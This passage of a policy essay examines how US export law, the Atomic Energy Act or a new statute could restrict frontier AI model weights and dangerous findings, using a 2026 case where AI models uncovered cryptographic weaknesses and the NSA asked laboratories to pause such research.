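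The criticism is mostly fair. After June 12, Anthropic needed permission to offer its best models to most of the world, and Lutnick could change the terms when he liked. This requirement was narrower than a normal licensing system, which would apply to every company, but OpenAI also went through government reviews of a model and called those reviews unsustainable. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in a statute.

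The case also suggests how officials might respond to a hosted model that revealed nuclear secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act, they would need an injunction and, for privately generated information, a published notice. An export letter needs neither and takes effect at once. Officials can also keep the stated reason vague, which would reveal less about which of the model's answers were right. For a quick shutdown, they would probably prefer export law, even though its legal basis is weaker. Export law would not stop an American who already had the weights from showing them to other Americans.

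### A new law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act

Congress could instead pass a law for AI. Mark and Scher examine two systems it might create. In one, developers would need approval before training a model, publishing its weights or letting customers use it. In the other, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, agencies could classify dangerous AI research, even if private researchers did it. The approval system would affect weights more directly.

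An agency can't set up either system alone, because it has only the powers Congress gives it. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear matters and export law deals with foreigners, so neither gives an agency clear authority over AI models in general when they stay inside the country. The president can't fill the gap by rewriting Executive Order 13526, because that order covers the government's own information. Mark and Scher expect the major questions doctrine to require a new law, though they say emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency.

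They also worry that ordinary rule-making would be too slow for AI. Congress could let an agency act faster by giving it more discretion. But if weights or research are speech, the First Amendment limits how much discretion a licensing agency can have, so it would be hard to write a law that allows fast action and stays within those limits.

Copying the definition of restricted data would be harder still. Nuclear weapons are a fairly distinct subject, whereas a better training method might improve a medical chatbot and a hacking tool equally. If Congress restricted "all data concerning" dangerous AI, much of the field's research could become secret as soon as it was created. Automatic classification rarely affected people outside the government's program in 1946, but private companies do most frontier AI research, and some of them are Chinese.

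Mark and Scher note that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no other group is widely reported to have one, though they say secrecy's contribution may be indirect. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium could explain most of this limited spread. They compare chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. If the comparison holds, controlling chips might achieve more than classifying papers. Chip controls would achieve less for weights, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

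A narrower law could cover only weights, and only after an official had tested the model and signed a decision. Under such a law, weights would not be born classified, but a developer would know which file was secret.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not name the affected algorithms, and wrote that the public faced no immediate threat.

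No law makes a discovery like this secret as soon as it is made, though the Atomic Energy Act might have if the models had worked out a new detail of nuclear weapon design. Executive Order 13526 lists cryptology among the subjects that can be classified, but private companies made these discoveries, and reporting them did not give the government ownership or control. Officials could classify their own analysis of the weaknesses. They could have sought a secrecy order only if a company had applied for a patent, and export rules could at most have kept unpublished methods from foreigners.

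The National Security Agency instead asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with it, according to a New York Times report summarised in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). It is less certain how fully they complied. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, could not establish whether every laboratory had paused. A day later, Faisal's *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused, with Anthropic's work on hold since October. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause.

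In 1978 the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent. The government withdrew the order within months after a public outcry. Most research on codes was never submitted for a patent, so secrecy orders on patent applications did not cover it. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing them, though Davida, a member of the panel, dissented.

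A request may be harder to refuse in 2026. Commerce had shut down Anthropic's best models months earlier, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He likens this to a secret regulatory regime. The companies also had their own reasons to cooperate, since they use the same cryptography as everyone else.

The NSA is now considering firmer rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do with AI in this area and give the agency a first look at important findings, according to the same Reuters report. These rules would be much like the controls on restricted data. The government could write such terms into its contracts, but it would need a company's consent or some other legal authority to impose them on private research.

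Keeping the methods secret is not enough, because a model that found a weakness once might find it again. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop them from helping with new attacks. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. The companies are guarding these weights partly because of what the models can work out, and that kind of case fits the Atomic Energy Act's definition worst.

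The findings may not have to stay secret for long, though. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, and that newer encryption standards use different mathematics without these weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. Once everyone has switched, the findings will mainly threaten old messages that someone has saved. A nuclear weapon design has no comparable date after which it becomes less dangerous, so a voluntary pause would do much less to protect it.
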